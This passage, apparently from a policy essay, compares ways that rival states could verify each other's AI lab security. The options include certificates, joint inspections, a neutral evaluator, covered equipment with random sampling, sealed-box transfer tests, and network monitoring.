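| Technical monitoring | How much data leaves through monitored connections, day and night | Drives that staff carry out, and copies elsewhere |

**Accepting the certificate** costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, but the rival has to trust the host country's certification body to fail one of that country's most valuable companies if its security is inadequate. A record of refused and withdrawn certificates would be good evidence that it would, but BSI, for example, lists only the sites that passed. Accepting the certificate may be enough between allies, since the main European schemes already accept each other's audits by custom.

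**Joint teams** have a long history in nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Each side can also retaliate if the other's inspectors misbehave. An escort can prevent theft during the visit, but the inspectors will still remember what they saw. The host can also make its security look better than usual by posting extra guards during the visit. Short notice reduces this problem, but it gives the lab less time to hide legitimate secrets.

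**A neutral evaluator** keeps the rival's officials out of the lab. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require an international agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. States would also run their own verification alongside the agency's. A neutral body would have to hire experts away from the labs and their suppliers. Its files would also be a target for theft, because they would list weak points at every lab it had inspected. The body could destroy its working papers after each visit, but then no later evaluator could reuse them.

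**Covering the sensitive parts of a site** is an established compromise. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, and inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter. At an AI lab, the host could cover the screens and let inspectors choose equipment cabinets at random to open. If eight of 400 cabinets contained a forbidden outside connection and the inspectors opened 40, they would have a 57% chance of finding at least one.

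The inspectors could also run the unannounced transfer test from Example AI's certificate. A sealed box that both sides had examined would send the random numbers, then show a green light if staff stopped the transfer in time, or a red one if they didn't. This would hide the exact reaction time, but only if the agreement limited the number of tests. Otherwise, inspectors could change the time limit and halve the range of possible reaction times with each test. Ten tests would narrow a 24-hour range to about a minute and a half.

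The box has to be trustworthy, and hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module, despite its high security certification.

Technical monitoring could replace many visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two kinds of video inspection as relatively established. In one, an auditor in another country directs a live walk through the data centre, for example by asking the camera operator to turn left and show a serial number. This is meant to confirm where chips are, and it is still relatively invasive. Video could show that a guard post exists, but not whether the guards would respond to an alarm.

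*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network devices to monitor all of a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. The devices are meant to confirm what the cluster computes, but they could presumably also measure how much data leaves. Spies might exploit the monitoring equipment itself, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to check its design and the host to limit what it can transmit. They estimate that precise monitoring could require millions of devices, one for each AI chip. Monitoring only a data centre's outside connections should take far fewer.

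Some checks require examining the lab's data more closely, which the rival's computers could do inside a shared facility. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the rival supplies and guards the computers, while the host controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, including radio signals. The host's data could go in, and little more than a pass or fail would come out. The facility could check records from Example AI's network without giving the rival a copy, but it couldn't detect whether the lab had left anything out.

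The options work best in combination, and when the claim being certified is modest. Two rivals could plausibly agree that each other's labs should withstand criminals, then check this with a neutral evaluator, covered equipment and a sealed transfer test. Any weaknesses this revealed would be of limited value to an intelligence agency that already has better ways in. Certifying that a lab can withstand the rival's intelligence agency is much harder, because the evaluator would have to look for the weaknesses that the agency would most like to know about, and the lab would have good reason to keep the evaluator away from them.
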